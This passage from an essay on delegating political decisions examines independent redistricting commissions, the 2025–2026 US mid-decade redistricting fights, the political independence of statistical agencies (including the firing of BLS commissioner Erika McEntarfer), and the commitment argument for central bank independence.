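Australia's parliament could reject a new electoral map until the 1980s, and Britain's could until 2020. Each of Britain's four nations has a boundary commission, led in practice by a senior judge who serves as deputy chair. The commissions drew the maps, but both Houses of Parliament had to approve them. In 1969 the Labour government had its MPs vote down proposals that would probably have cost it seats, and the 1970 election used the old boundaries. In 2013 the Liberal Democrats, who had fallen out with their Conservative coalition partners over reform of the House of Lords, voted with Labour to postpone a review. As a result, England's constituencies in the 2019 election were still based on the electoral register of 2000.

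These episodes show that politicians can benefit from a map they did not draw. As people move, an old map comes to favour one party, and a veto lets that party keep it. The Parliamentary Constituencies Act 2020 removed the veto. The government must now put the commissions' final maps into effect by an order on which Parliament does not vote. The Act also requires the number of voters in nearly every constituency to be within 5 per cent of the national average, with exceptions for a few islands, and it cancelled an earlier plan to cut the number of MPs from 650 to 600. Parliament still decides how many seats there are and how equal they must be, but it no longer votes on their boundaries. The 2024 election was the first held under these rules.

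California's Citizens Redistricting Commission balances party interests, whereas Australia and Britain look for people without them. Voters created the commission in 2008 to draw the state legislature's districts and added congressional districts in 2010. The state auditor's office screens applicants and shortlists 60, and party leaders in the legislature may strike up to 24 of them. The auditor then draws eight names by lot, and those eight choose six more, to make five Democrats, five Republicans and four people from neither party. A map needs nine votes, including three from each group. The commissioners may not consider where sitting members live, and may not draw a district to help or hurt a party.

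The lottery makes it hard to plant a loyalist, and the voting rule prevents any party from imposing a map alone. The rule also allows deadlock, in which case the state's supreme court appoints experts to draw the lines.

### Do independent mapmakers draw better maps?

A map drawn without partisan intent can still favor one party. Democrats cluster in American cities, so compact districts tend to give them a few enormous majorities, as the packed districts do for Orange in Map 2. *Gerrymandering and geographic polarization have reduced electoral competition* (Jasny, Simko and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by comparing each state's real map with 5,000 computer-drawn maps that follow the state's legal rules and ignore party.

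For the maps that followed the 2020 census, the simulations contained about 50 House districts with an expected margin under five points, and the real maps contained 34. By this estimate, gerrymandering eliminated about 16 close seats. But a decade earlier, the simulations had contained 67. The number fell because rural areas became more Republican and cities more Democratic, and a commission cannot draw a close district where opposing voters no longer live near each other.

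Several of the same researchers used this baseline to estimate the effect of reform in *Redistricting Reforms Reduce Gerrymandering by Constraining Partisan Actors* (McCartan, Ebowe and colleagues, 2024), which compares the maps that states drew after the 2010 and 2020 censuses. They first reduced each state's mixture of commissions, vetoes and court review to a single score, called leeway. To calculate it, they treated redistricting as a game in which each party pushes the map as far its own way as the rules allow. Leeway is close to 4 where a party in full control can do as it likes and 0 where the parties have no influence. Michigan dropped from the highest score to 0 after 2018, when its voters moved map-drawing from the legislature to a commission that officials choose partly by lottery and whose maps no politician can veto.

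The researchers then compared changes in states that had reformed with changes in states that had not. A reform as large as Michigan's brought the real map about half a seat closer to the simulated ones and raised the share of competitive seats from 25 to 38 per cent. Half a seat is a lot, because a congressional gerrymander usually gains a party no more than one or two seats per state. But both estimates are imprecise. The plausible range is from almost zero to just over one seat for the first effect, and from 24 to 51 per cent for the share of competitive seats.

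McCartan and colleagues also found that a commission helps much less if politicians keep a way around it. New York's bipartisan commission failed to agree on a map, so the legislature drew one. The state's highest court struck that map down, and a court-appointed expert drew its replacement. Ohio lets the legislature go first and turns to a backup commission if the parties cannot agree. McCartan and colleagues estimate that Michigan's rules, if every state adopted them, would elect about 22 more Democrats to the House, while the New York and Ohio models would reduce bias less and not make seats more responsive to votes. These estimates extrapolate from a few reformed states to all the others. The study also cannot separate the effects of Michigan's lottery, strict criteria, court review and lack of vetoes, because the state adopted them together.

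Maps drawn by independent mapmakers can still favor one party. *Widespread Partisan Gerrymandering Mostly Cancels Nationally, but Reduces Electoral Competition* (2022) uses similar simulations and finds a measurable Democratic tilt in Michigan's commission map and a Republican tilt in Iowa's. It does not count these as gerrymanders because nonpartisan people drew the maps. That is reasonable if the concern is motive, but it will not satisfy a Michigan Republican who cares about the result.

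Aybas and colleagues make the longest comparison, covering House elections from 2002 to 2024. They found that maps drawn by single-party legislatures generally produced less proportional results than maps drawn by courts, nonpartisan bodies or legislatures under split control. This is a correlation. The study lacks the before-and-after design of the Michigan comparison, and states that use commissions may differ in other ways.

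The verdict depends on the measure used. The efficiency gap, a popular measure of gerrymandering, compares the votes that each party wastes, either on losing candidates or on winners who already had enough. If half the votes in a district count as enough, Orange wastes 5 votes under Map 1 and Purple wastes 20. The gap is 15 votes out of 50, or 30 per cent in Orange's favour. Map 2 gives a gap of 30 per cent in Purple's favour. Map 3 gives each party seats in exact proportion to its votes, but it still shows a gap of 10 per cent in Purple's favour, because the efficiency gap treats a seat bonus for the larger party as neutral. Aybas and colleagues found that this measure makes Republican legislatures look much worse than Democratic ones, and that the difference shrinks under measures based on proportionality.

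National estimates have the same problem. An Associated Press analysis in the Daily Herald concluded that the 220–215 Republican majority of 2024 almost exactly matched the parties' share of the vote. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns against gerrymandering, estimated that manipulated maps had given Republicans a net 16 seats that year. Both findings can be true, because geography or luck in some states can offset gains from deliberate manipulation in others.

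Most people can agree that districts should have equal populations, but there is no similar agreement on what a fair partisan outcome is. Australia's law avoids the question by leaving party out of the criteria for drawing districts. Michigan's constitution forbids maps that give any party a disproportionate advantage, so its commissioners have to decide what counts as disproportionate. California's commission may not favour a party. On the map it drew, Democrats won 43 of the state's 52 House seats in 2024, while Donald Trump took 38 per cent of its presidential vote.

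### The redistricting war of 2025 and 2026

American states normally redraw their districts once a decade, after the census. In the summer of 2025 President Trump urged Republican states to do it early, to protect the party's narrow majority in the House. Texas went first, with a map meant to give Republicans five more seats. Trump had won 56 per cent of the Texas vote in 2024, and The Texas Tribune (2025) calculated that he would have carried 79 per cent of the districts on the proposed map, up from 71 per cent on the old one. Missouri and North Carolina followed with maps meant to add one Republican seat each, and California's Democrats responded with a map meant to flip five Republican seats. Ohio had to redraw anyway, and a Utah court imposed a map with one safe Democratic seat because the legislature's version had broken a voter-approved law against gerrymandering.

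Courts decided much of what followed:

- **Texas.** In November 2025 a federal court blocked the map as a racial gerrymander. The Supreme Court let the state use it a few weeks later and reversed the lower court in April 2026.
- **California.** In February 2026 the Supreme Court refused to block the Democratic map.
- **Louisiana.** On 29 April 2026, in *Louisiana v. Callais*, the Supreme Court made it much harder to challenge a map under the Voting Rights Act for weakening minority voters. Florida, Tennessee, Louisiana and Alabama enacted new maps within about five weeks.
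- **Virginia.** Voters narrowly approved a Democratic map in April 2026. On 8 May the state's supreme court voided the vote by four to three.
- **Missouri.** Opponents collected more than 300,000 signatures to force a referendum on the new map. In September, as CBS News' *Supreme Court again blocks Missouri's new congressional map drawn to give Republicans* an edge reports, the justices kept it out of the 2026 election.

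By June, Republicans hoped to gain up to 16 seats from the new maps and Democrats up to six, according to an Associated Press story carried by PBS. About two in five Americans lived in a state with new districts.

Without a commission to take the blame, politicians who reject a map that favors their party can lose their seats, as happened in Indiana. In December 2025, 21 Republican state senators joined the Democrats to defeat a map that would have eliminated both of the state's Democratic seats. Trump had threatened to back challengers against them. Seven of the 21 sought renomination in 2026, and five lost.

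Democrats won at least 257 of the 435 House seats on 3 November 2026. Forecasters had rated nine of the districts that Republicans redrew as toss-ups or leaning Democratic, and Cameron (2026) reports in *Why Republican redistricting flopped* that Republicans lost all nine. John Bisognano, who runs the Democrats' redistricting campaign, called the Republican redistricting an "utter and complete failure" in *Election Shows that Democrats Destroyed Trump's Gerrymandering Scheme* (2026).

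Bisognano compared the results with what Republicans had hoped for, which leaves open how they would have done on the old maps. Trende (2026), in *Did Re-Redistricting Actually Hurt Republicans?*, estimated this by applying each state's typical swing since 2024 to the old districts. North Carolina came out at ten Democrats and four Republicans on either map. The two seats that Republicans lost in Texas would probably have gone to Democrats anyway. Trende, an elections analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls the method a rough heuristic, since different candidates might have run in the old districts. Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, a later analysis for the nonpartisan news site Votebeat, found that Republicans won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps. The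 gerrymanders therefore probably did not backfire, although Republicans gained far less from them than they wanted. Louisiana does not finish voting until 12 December.

Texas ended up close to Map 2. Democratic candidates won 52.6 per cent of the House vote there and 14 of the 38 seats. Trende estimates that Democrats would have won about 15 seats under the older map, which Republicans had also drawn.

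### When voters overrule the commission

California's legislature could not redraw the state's congressional map on its own, as Texas's did, because voters had given that power to a commission and suspending it took another vote. The legislature put Proposition 50 on the ballot, with a map drawn by a Democratic consultant to replace the commission's in 2026, 2028 and 2030. On 4 November 2025, 64.4 per cent of voters approved it. The commission will resume drawing the map after the 2030 census.

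Pettit wanted to keep boundaries away from politicians with a stake in them, but said little about a public that might want to hand them back. According to The Irish Times' *Transferring power from politicians to ‘unelected agents’ can help democracy*, he told a Dublin audience that depoliticization works only if there is "a very lively community" to keep an eye on the appointees. California's voters were engaged, and they still sided with the Democrats against the commission. The commission did some good even in defeat, because the Democrats had to explain themselves in public, win a statewide vote and accept an end date to get around it. Texas Republicans needed only a majority in each chamber of the legislature and the governor's signature.

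Still, Proposition 50 was not hands-off control, because Californians left the commission's mandate alone and made one decision for it. Under hands-off control, they might have changed the commission's membership or criteria and left it to draw a new map. Congress would be doing something similar if it left the Federal Reserve's goals in place and voted on the next three interest rates.

Voters also have a stake in where boundaries are drawn. In the 50-voter state, a referendum on Map 1 would pass by 30 votes to 20, and the Purple voters would lose all their seats through a democratic procedure. Madison's complaint about majorities judging their own cause applies directly, however many people vote. If legislators should not decide boundaries because they care who wins, it is hard to see why voters who care just as much should decide them.

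In practice voters may care less. In November 2026 more than 61 per cent of voters in Missouri, which Trump had won easily, rejected the Republican map. Virginia leans Democratic, and its Democratic map got only 51.6 per cent. Three votes are too few to establish a pattern, and Republicans were unpopular by the time of the Missouri vote. But Missouri's voters turned down an advantage for the party that usually wins there, which its legislators had not done.

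The Virginia court's ruling suggests that delaying changes to the rules is better than either trusting voters or excluding them. The state's constitution requires the legislature to pass an amendment twice, with an election in between, before the public votes on it. The judges voided the referendum because early voting had already begun when legislators first passed the amendment. This kind of delay makes it harder for people to rewrite the rules for an upcoming election. Voters could keep full power over how a commission works if any change took effect only after the next election or two, when nobody can be sure which party it will help.

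### Is it fair to hold back alone?

Supporters of Proposition 50 replied that the House is a single national chamber. If California keeps fair lines while Texas does not, Californian Democrats lose influence over national laws that bind them as much as anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom had written to Trump in August 2025 offering to stop redistricting if the other states did. A Republican could accept in principle the reason behind the offer, that neither party should win the House by drawing lines, whereas a Democrat could not accept "electing Republicans is better" as a reason.

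The trouble is that the response harms voters who had no part in what happened in Texas. A Republican in northern California does not get her representative back because a Democrat in Houston has also lost one. The two gerrymanders cancel out only if we count parties instead of people. Both also reduce competition. Kosuke Imai, a Harvard political scientist who worked on the simulation studies, told Cameron before the election that gerrymandering does this even when the party that drew the lines loses seats. The Democrats, who stood to gain, also decided how large the response should be.

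Democrats gained very little from California's new map. Trende estimates that the same swing on the commission's map would have cut the state's Republicans from nine seats to five, and perhaps four. The new map left them with about four. Nobody could have known in 2025 that the swing would be so large, so the decision to replace the commission's map looks worse now than it did then. In a close year, five seats might have decided who controlled the House.

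It seems unfair to ask one state to hold back indefinitely while its rivals do not, but retaliation harms the wrong people. Australia and Britain avoid the dilemma because a single law covers every seat in the chamber, so no party has to give up an advantage that its opponent keeps. American commissions cover only some seats. McCartan and colleagues count 15 states where a commission of some kind drew the first map after 2020, compared with 29 where the legislature did. Congress has the constitutional power to set rules for House elections in every state, but attempts to use it against gerrymandering have failed, including the Freedom to Vote Act of 2021.

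Another round of redistricting may already be under way. *How every state could draw a new House map for 2028* (Wolf, 2026), written for a pro-Democratic newsletter, counts up to a dozen states that Democrats could redraw before the next House elections and at most ten for Republicans. Some Democratic politicians have begun to distance themselves from redrawing. Wolf calls this a strategic mistake, arguing that the threat of new maps would give Democrats leverage to pass a national ban. On his figures, the middle district of the 2026 map leans about 3 points further towards Republicans than the country does, and the likeliest Democratic redraws would reduce that to 0.3. By then, both parties would have shown over several years that they could not be trusted without a national rule, and neither would have much to lose from one.

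## Official statistics

Official statistics affect what people know when they vote. Government employees produce the figures for jobs, prices and growth, and a government that seeks re-election on its economic record has an obvious reason to want flattering ones.

Statisticians try to find out something that is already the case, whereas boundary commissioners choose among many maps that would all satisfy the law. Nobody loses control of policy when statisticians succeed. If they report that unemployment has doubled, elected politicians can still spend money on the problem, cut taxes or do nothing. Waldron and Bellamy's argument for equal votes therefore has much less force here. People who disagree about what to do deserve an equal say, but a majority vote can't settle what the unemployment rate is.

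False figures also disable both safeguards Pettit relies on, elections and contestation. Suppose prices rise by 20 per cent in a year and the government publishes a figure of 8 per cent. Voters notice that their shopping costs more, but each sees prices in only a few shops, so a minister can tell them they have been unlucky. A pension tied to the official index rises by 8 per cent and buys a tenth less than it did a year earlier. If the pensioner appeals, the tribunal will look up the index and find that she has received what the law promises.

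Measurement involves some choices that matter to a lot of people, such as who counts as unemployed or how to calculate the cost of living in a house you own. Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, cite a survey in which 95 per cent of businesses said government data were important to their decisions. They also estimate that an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the US consumer price index could cost either pensioners or the Treasury about $1 billion. The best way to keep such choices impartial is to make them in advance, when nobody knows which party next month's figure will help.

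### Rules for producing a number

The Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation* sets out four duties that Congress has given federal statistical agencies. The agencies must publish relevant and timely information, work accurately, stay objective and keep people's answers confidential. In October 2024 the government turned these duties into detailed rules, known as the Trust Regulation. The text, available on govinfo, covers both the agencies and the departments that house them.

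A statistical agency's most basic protection is that it decides how to collect and calculate its figures. Its parent department may not insist on approving the contents before publication. The agency must also publish its release dates for the whole year before the year begins, and explain any change. Without a calendar, a minister could hold back a bad figure until after an election.

Everyone must get the figures at the same time, with limited exceptions, and department staff may not comment on them before the release. One exception lets the president's economic advisers see the jobs figures the evening before. In June 2018, about an hour before the release, President Trump tweeted that he was looking forward to the numbers. Traders correctly took this as a hint that they would be good. Britain's statistics office stopped giving ministers an early look in 2017, which seems safer.

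Agencies must also describe their methods, state the known weaknesses of their data and disclose errors they discover after publication. This lets outsiders check the work, but it gives a list of the statisticians' mistakes to anyone who wants to call them incompetent.

Protected tenure is the weak point for official statistics. The president, with the Senate's consent, appoints the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the American figures for jobs and consumer prices. The statute, in govinfo's *Title 29—Labor*, sets a four-year term "unless sooner removed" and names no grounds for removal. The commissioner therefore lacks for-cause protection, the rule that an official can lose the job only for stated faults.

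### Why the numbers change

Statisticians revise figures because they publish them before all the data have arrived. Suppose an agency surveys 100 firms that employed 10,000 people last month. By the first deadline 60 firms have answered, and their workforce has grown from 6,000 to 6,030, or half a per cent. The agency assumes that the other firms grew at the same rate and announces 50 new jobs. Then the other 40 firms answer, and their workforce has shrunk from 4,000 to 3,980. The gain across all 100 firms was 10 jobs, so the agency cuts its estimate by four fifths, even though nobody made a mistake.

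According to *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers* (Baker, 2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys almost 120,000 businesses and public bodies each month. It publishes a first jobs estimate within a few weeks and revises it in each of the following two months. In early July 2025, it reported that the country gained 144,000 jobs in May and 147,000 in June. On 1 August, it cut those gains to 19,000 and 14,000, a combined reduction of 258,000.

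The August 2025 revision looks less alarming beside total American payrolls of about 158 million jobs, because it changed the bureau's estimate of that total by roughly one job in 600. Monthly job growth is a small difference between two very large numbers, so a slight error in either can be larger than the growth itself. Bloom and colleagues calculate that, across 482 releases since 1985, the revision to the previous two months averaged 78,950 jobs up or down. The August 2025 revision was the 28th largest. The latest report, on 4 December 2026, revised the previous two months down by 78,000 jobs, almost exactly the average. *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger 2026) described the report's payroll figures as "soft but not terrible".

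Once a year the bureau also checks its survey against unemployment insurance records, which cover nearly every worker. The survey misses firms that have closed, because they don't reply, and new firms not yet in the sample. Baker gives the resulting corrections as 598,000 fewer jobs for the year to March 2024, 898,000 fewer for the next year and, on a preliminary estimate, 79,000 fewer for the year after that. Two large overestimates in a row are a fair reason to ask whether the survey's methods need work.

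### The dismissal of Erika McEntarfer

On 31 July 2025 the American Statistical Association published a gloomy report on the cuts to federal statistics, but concluded that people could still trust the published figures and that it had seen no meddling in them by the executive branch. The next morning the Bureau of Labor Statistics published its 258,000-job revision, and within hours President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer.

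McEntarfer was an economist with more than 20 years in government. President Biden had nominated her, and 86 senators had voted to confirm her, including JD Vance, who was Trump's vice president when she was fired. At first she did not believe she had been fired. Then she noticed an email that the White House had sent 20 minutes earlier. Treasury & Risk's *Former BLS chief recounts shock of getting fired over jobs data* (2025) reproduces the email, which thanked her for her service and otherwise said only that her position was "terminated effective immediately".

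Trump gave his reasons on social media, writing that McEntarfer had "faked the Jobs Numbers" before the 2024 election to help Kamala Harris, and that the new figures were rigged to make him and the Republicans look bad. He pointed out that the bureau had overstated job growth by about 818,000 in the year to March 2024, and by 112,000 in August and September of that year.

Both numbers were the bureau's own corrections. It published the preliminary estimate of 818,000 in August 2024 and the 112,000 on 1 November, four days before the election. An official who wanted to help Harris would have held them back. According to Bloom and colleagues, the administration has never presented any evidence of manipulation or incompetence. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at a Crossroads* (2025) notes, in an addendum written after the dismissal, that the commissioner has no role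 in calculating the figures.

Mark Calabria, the government's chief statistician, offered a more general defence of political control. Asked that November about trust in the agencies, he said, "Everything in government is embedded in politics and is embedded in accountability" (Nextgov, *Federal statistical system needs help to meet its ‘basic mission’*, 2025). He has a point, since someone must be able to remove a commissioner who does the job badly, and the bureau does have problems. Fewer people answer its surveys, and in July 2025 it could not collect almost a fifth of its price data. But a president who wanted to hold the commissioner accountable for that could have ordered an outside review, published it and acted on its findings. Trump instead acted on the day of the release, because of a number he disliked.

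McEntarfer's deputy, William Wiatrowski, ran the bureau for the next year. Trump nominated E. J. Antoni, a conservative economist who had criticised the bureau, and withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. He then chose Brett Matsumoto, an inflation specialist who had joined the bureau in 2015. The Senate confirmed Matsumoto on 7 August 2026 by 51 votes to 47, but the vote covered dozens of nominees, so the margin is weak evidence of support for him. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, describes a warm reception from private economists. Matsumoto promised that career staff would approve any change of method and that the bureau would announce it beforehand.

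A few hours before the vote, the bureau had published its largest downward revisions since the ones that led to McEntarfer's firing. It had also reported job losses in several months and a jump in inflation, so it does not appear to be falsifying its figures to please the president. Still, Matsumoto holds the post on the same terms as McEntarfer did, and a republican would say he is safe only as long as the president tolerates bad news.

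The bureau has also shrunk, from 2,321 employees at the end of the 2024 budget year to 1,846 in July 2026, a fall of 20.5 per cent (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, *2026 Midyear Update*, 2026). Twelve of its 36 leadership posts were vacant. Months before the dismissal, the government had begun to lay off new employees and pay others to leave, so the dismissal did not cause most of this. The bureau has since cut its sample of consumer prices and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. With fewer staff and less data, it will probably make more errors, which someone may then cite as evidence of bad faith.

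### Putting a price on trust

Bloom and colleagues treated the dismissal as a natural experiment. Their event study compared the Economic Policy Uncertainty Index just before and just after the dismissal, on the assumption that little else changed. The index tracks the share of American newspaper articles that contain terms about uncertainty and economic policy.

The index averaged 251 in the week before 1 August 2025 and 378 in the week that began that day, a rise of 126.8 points, or about half. Of the 482 jobs releases since 1985, only four came with a larger jump. But the rise may also reflect the revision itself, which was bad news, and Adriana Kugler's announcement the same day that she was resigning from the Federal Reserve's board.

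To allow for the revision, the researchers measured how the index had usually moved after revisions of different sizes, which reduced the rise to 118.4 points. They then estimated in two ways how much of the remaining rise was due to the dismissal. The first divides the number of articles that mention McEntarfer by the total for her and Kugler, which gives 70 per cent. The second, which they prefer, is the share of articles mentioning uncertainty that also mention McEntarfer or the bureau. That was 47 out of 253, or 19 per cent, which attributes 22 points of the rise to the dismissal.

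To turn points into dollars, they used a 2016 estimate that a 90-point rise lasting a month goes with a 1.1 per cent fall in industrial production. A 22-point rise would then mean a fall of about 0.27 per cent, or $83.6 billion in a $31.1 trillion economy. Since they had measured only one week, they multiplied this by 12/52 to get $19.3 billion. The table shows how much the result depends on the share. The last column divides each loss by the bureau's annual budget of $704 million.

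| Share of the rise blamed on the dismissal | Rise in the index | Lost output | Loss per $1 of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 118.4 points | $103.9 billion | $148 |
| 70 per cent | 83.4 points | $73.2 billion | $104 |
| 19 per cent (preferred) | 22.0 points | $19.3 billion | $27 |

*The Value of Reliable Statistics* rounds the last figure to about $25 of benefit for every $1 of budget.

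The jump in the index is good evidence that the dismissal alarmed people, but the dollar figure is much less certain. The researchers did not observe a loss of output. They inferred it from a relationship in earlier data, and they applied a figure for industrial production to the whole economy, which is mostly services, where output fluctuates less. There was also much other news that week besides McEntarfer and Kugler, including an order Trump signed the evening before the dismissal, setting new tariffs on dozens of countries. The 19 per cent share allows for other causes, but counting the articles that mention a subject is a crude way to find out what caused the worry in them. With only one event, it is also impossible to check whether the method would give a similar answer twice.

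The ratio compares the cost of one blow to public trust with the cost of running the bureau. It does not mean that another dollar for the bureau would produce $25 of growth, since the firing cost nothing and the budget did not change that day. The researchers think their estimate is conservative, because the public never lost all faith in the bureau's data and because the estimate leaves out the data's many other uses. Groshen ran the bureau from 2013 to 2017, so she is not a disinterested judge of its worth, though anyone can redo the arithmetic.

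### Argentina and Greece

Argentina's government tampered with its inflation figures. Early in 2007, under President Néstor Kirchner, it took over the consumer price index at the national statistics institute and removed Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician in charge, who had refused to tell officials which shops were in her sample. For years afterwards the official inflation rate stayed around 10 per cent, while private economists and some provincial statistics offices estimated that inflation was above 20 per cent. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites and found that they were rising almost three times as fast as the official index.

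People noticed that Argentina's official inflation figures were false. In 2011 the government began to fine consultancies that published their own estimates, so opposition members of Congress used their parliamentary immunity to publish an average of the private figures every month. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured Argentina in 2013 for its inaccurate data, the first time it had done this to any country. The deception still took money from people who held bonds linked to the official index. Its effect on elections is harder to judge. Voters re-elected Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, who had succeeded her husband as president, by a wide margin in 2011, when the economy was growing fast. A new government took office in December 2015, suspended the index and rebuilt it, and the IMF lifted its censure in November 2016, most of a decade after the manipulation began.

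Greece prosecuted an honest statistician, Andreas Georgiou, a former IMF economist who took over the national statistics office in 2010. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, had repeatedly refused to vouch for Greek figures before he arrived. His office raised its estimate of the 2009 budget deficit from 13.6 to 15.4 per cent of national income, and Eurostat accepted that figure and his later ones without reservation. In 2013 prosecutors charged him with inflating the deficit and so helping foreign lenders to justify harsh spending cuts. Judges dropped and revived the charge several times before it lapsed in 2019.

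In 2017 a court did convict Georgiou of something else, and gave him a two-year suspended sentence for sending the deficit figures to Eurostat without letting his office's board vote on them. The European code of practice for statistics makes the head of the office solely responsible for such decisions, for the good reason that the size of a deficit should not be decided by a vote. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had denied him a fair hearing because the country's highest court had not explained why it refused to consult the EU's court.

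### Presidents, ministers and prosecutors

Pettit writes mainly about elected representatives and parliaments. In Australia, where he was writing, ministers sit in parliament and usually command a majority in its lower house, so an arrangement that keeps parliament at a distance tends to keep ministers at a distance too. American and Argentine presidents win office separately from the legislature. In both countries the president's side pressured the statisticians, and some legislators pushed back.

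Republican senators helped stop Antoni's nomination. For the 2026 budget year, the administration asked Congress to cut the Bureau of Labor Statistics' budget by 8 per cent, but Congress raised it by 0.6 per cent. Legislators also do harm, mostly by neglect. Congress has let the bureau's budget lose a fifth of its purchasing power since 2009, as Pierson and colleagues show. In late 2025 Congress and the president failed to agree on a budget for 43 days, so the bureau could not publish an unemployment rate for October, the first month it had ever missed.

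The executive also has quieter ways to interfere. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding small random errors to figures to protect people's privacy, though they may still publish less detail. The department might be right, since the errors distort figures for small places and some researchers dislike them. But the Trust Regulation leaves that decision to the agencies. The administration has also proposed moving the Bureau of Labor Statistics into the Commerce Department.

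The legislature's hands-off control is not enough if the executive can still dismiss the head of the statistics agency at will. Congress could allow dismissal only for cause and require the reasons to be published. How far it may restrict a president's power to remove officials is a constitutional dispute that matters even more for the Federal Reserve. These protections would fit Pettit's principles, since his list of republican devices includes spreading power among several bodies. But they would extend his argument, which he phrases mostly in terms of parliament, to presidents and ministers.

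A rule against dismissal would not have protected Georgiou, who finished his five-year term and was still defending himself in court afterwards. His opponents used contestation against him by taking their complaint to criminal courts, although Eurostat could recalculate the deficit and had already accepted the figure. Anyone should be able to challenge an official figure before a body that can check the calculations, but a statistician who has followed the published method should be protected from prosecution over the result.

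## Interest rates

Statisticians report what has happened to prices and jobs, and central bankers use those reports to set interest rates. When a central bank raises its rate, loans become more expensive, households and firms spend less, and prices rise more slowly. A cut has the opposite effect, usually raising output and jobs within about a year, while most of the extra inflation comes later.

Most rich countries let an appointed central bank set interest rates. The usual defence, that politicians can't be trusted with the power to lower them, combines two arguments. The self-interest argument is that governments want a boom before an election. The commitment argument applies even to a government that cares only about its citizens. The two arguments call for different kinds of officials, and only the self-interest argument is republican.

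### A boom before the election

In *The Political Business Cycle* (1975), the economist William Nordhaus worked out what a government would do if it cared only about votes and voters judged it by the recent past. It would cut rates ahead of the election, so that people voted while jobs were plentiful and inflation had not yet risen. Afterwards it would raise rates and let unemployment bring inflation down in time to repeat the cycle before the next election. Nordhaus looked for this pattern in nine democracies between 1947 and 1972. He found it clearly in Germany, New Zealand and the United States, faintly in France and Sweden, and hardly at all in Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan.

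Alberto Alesina, Gerald Cohen and Nouriel Roubini published a later test in 1992, covering 18 rich democracies. Governments tended to loosen monetary policy before elections, and inflation tended to rise afterward, but growth and unemployment showed little sign of moving with elections. Politicians seem to gain little from the loosening, and the public is still left with higher prices.

Pettit's argument also applies to interest rates, which politicians could cut to win votes, as they could build a bridge in a marginal seat. Taking the decision away from people who face elections removes that motive.

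### Why good intentions are not enough

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott published the commitment argument in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon gave it its best-known form in 1983. Suppose employers and unions agree pay rises every winter for the coming year, based on the inflation they expect. The government then chooses how much inflation to allow. If prices rise faster than expected, wages buy less than both sides planned, workers become cheaper to employ, and firms hire more of them. If inflation turns out as expected, firms hire no extra workers.

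Write π for actual inflation and πᵉ for expected inflation. The policymaker tries to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

The number *a* measures how much inflation hurts, and because π is squared, high inflation hurts much more than low inflation. The number *b* measures the value of the jobs gained from each point of surprise inflation. A public-spirited policymaker could want those jobs, because taxes and other obstacles keep employment lower than most people would like.

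By the time the policymaker chooses inflation, the pay deals are signed and πᵉ is fixed. Raising inflation slightly adds harm at the rate aπ and benefit at the rate b, so the policymaker raises it until the two are equal, at π = b/a. But employers and unions can work this out in advance, so they expect inflation of b/a and write it into their pay deals. That makes π − πᵉ zero, and employment does not rise.

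With a = 1 and b = 4, b/a is 4 per cent. The table shows the loss in each case, and a negative loss is a gain.

| | Actual inflation 0 per cent | Actual inflation 4 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| People expect 0 per cent | 0 | −8 |
| People expect 4 per cent | 16 | 8 |

Whatever inflation rate people expect, the policymaker's loss is 8 lower with 4 per cent inflation than with none. So people expect 4 per cent, they get it, and the country ends up with a loss of 8. If the policymaker could make a binding promise of zero inflation, the loss would be 0. A non-binding promise does not work, because if people believed it, the policymaker would gain by breaking it. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan to announce is no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes.

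Alan Blinder, a vice chairman of the Federal Reserve in the 1990s, later wrote that he had never felt this temptation or seen a colleague feel it. Central bankers know that surprises stop working, and they can decline to try. The model can partly account for this if the game repeats every year. Suppose a policymaker who breaks the promise once will face expectations of 4 per cent from then on. Cheating brings a gain of 8 this year and a loss of 8 in every later year, so the policymaker comes out ahead only by valuing each year at less than half as much as the one before. A government with a long future would keep its word without any central bank, but one that expects to lose the next election might not, so electoral self-interest makes the commitment problem worse.

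### Impartial officials and stubborn ones

If the problem is politicians' self-interest, anyone who doesn't face election could set interest rates, including a panel of citizens chosen by lot. But such a panel would not solve a commitment problem, because its members would share the public's values (a = 1 and b = 4) and would also choose 4 per cent inflation. Kenneth Rogoff therefore proposed in 1985 that a government should appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. A banker with a = 4 would choose 1 per cent, and the loss, measured by the public's own values, would fall from 8 to a half. The drawback is that such a banker may do too little in a recession.

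Rogoff's proposal fits badly with Pettit's later claim that central bankers represent citizens because they decide as citizens would in their place. The public gains from Rogoff's banker because she decides differently from them. Pettit's story about Andrea, who gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard, fits the proposal much better. Andrea has good reason to want Bob to refuse to give the keys back, even while she resents it.

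Majone, who defended unelected regulators because he worried about governments that cannot keep promises, drew a related distinction between agents and trustees. An agent saves the legislature time and should do what it wants, while a trustee makes the legislature's promises believable and so must be free to disagree with it. The trustee's freedom seems to conflict with hands-off control, because a legislature that can rewrite the central bank's mandate whenever it likes can still break its promise. The economist Bennett McCallum objected that delegation only moves the problem elsewhere.

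The answer to McCallum is that legislation is slow and public. Surprise inflation creates jobs only if it arrives before people can adjust their pay deals. A change to the Federal Reserve Act would take months of public argument, so nobody would be surprised by the time it passed. Congress can therefore keep full power over the mandate without regaining the temptation to inflate.

The commitment argument also applies far beyond monetary policy. Kydland and Prescott gave the example of a government that announces it will not protect houses on a flood plain. People build there anyway because they expect, correctly, that the government will pay for dams once enough of them have done so. Yet nobody concludes that an independent commission should run flood defence. As with Majone's pollution rules, the argument alone does not show which decisions to take away from politicians.

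### What the record shows

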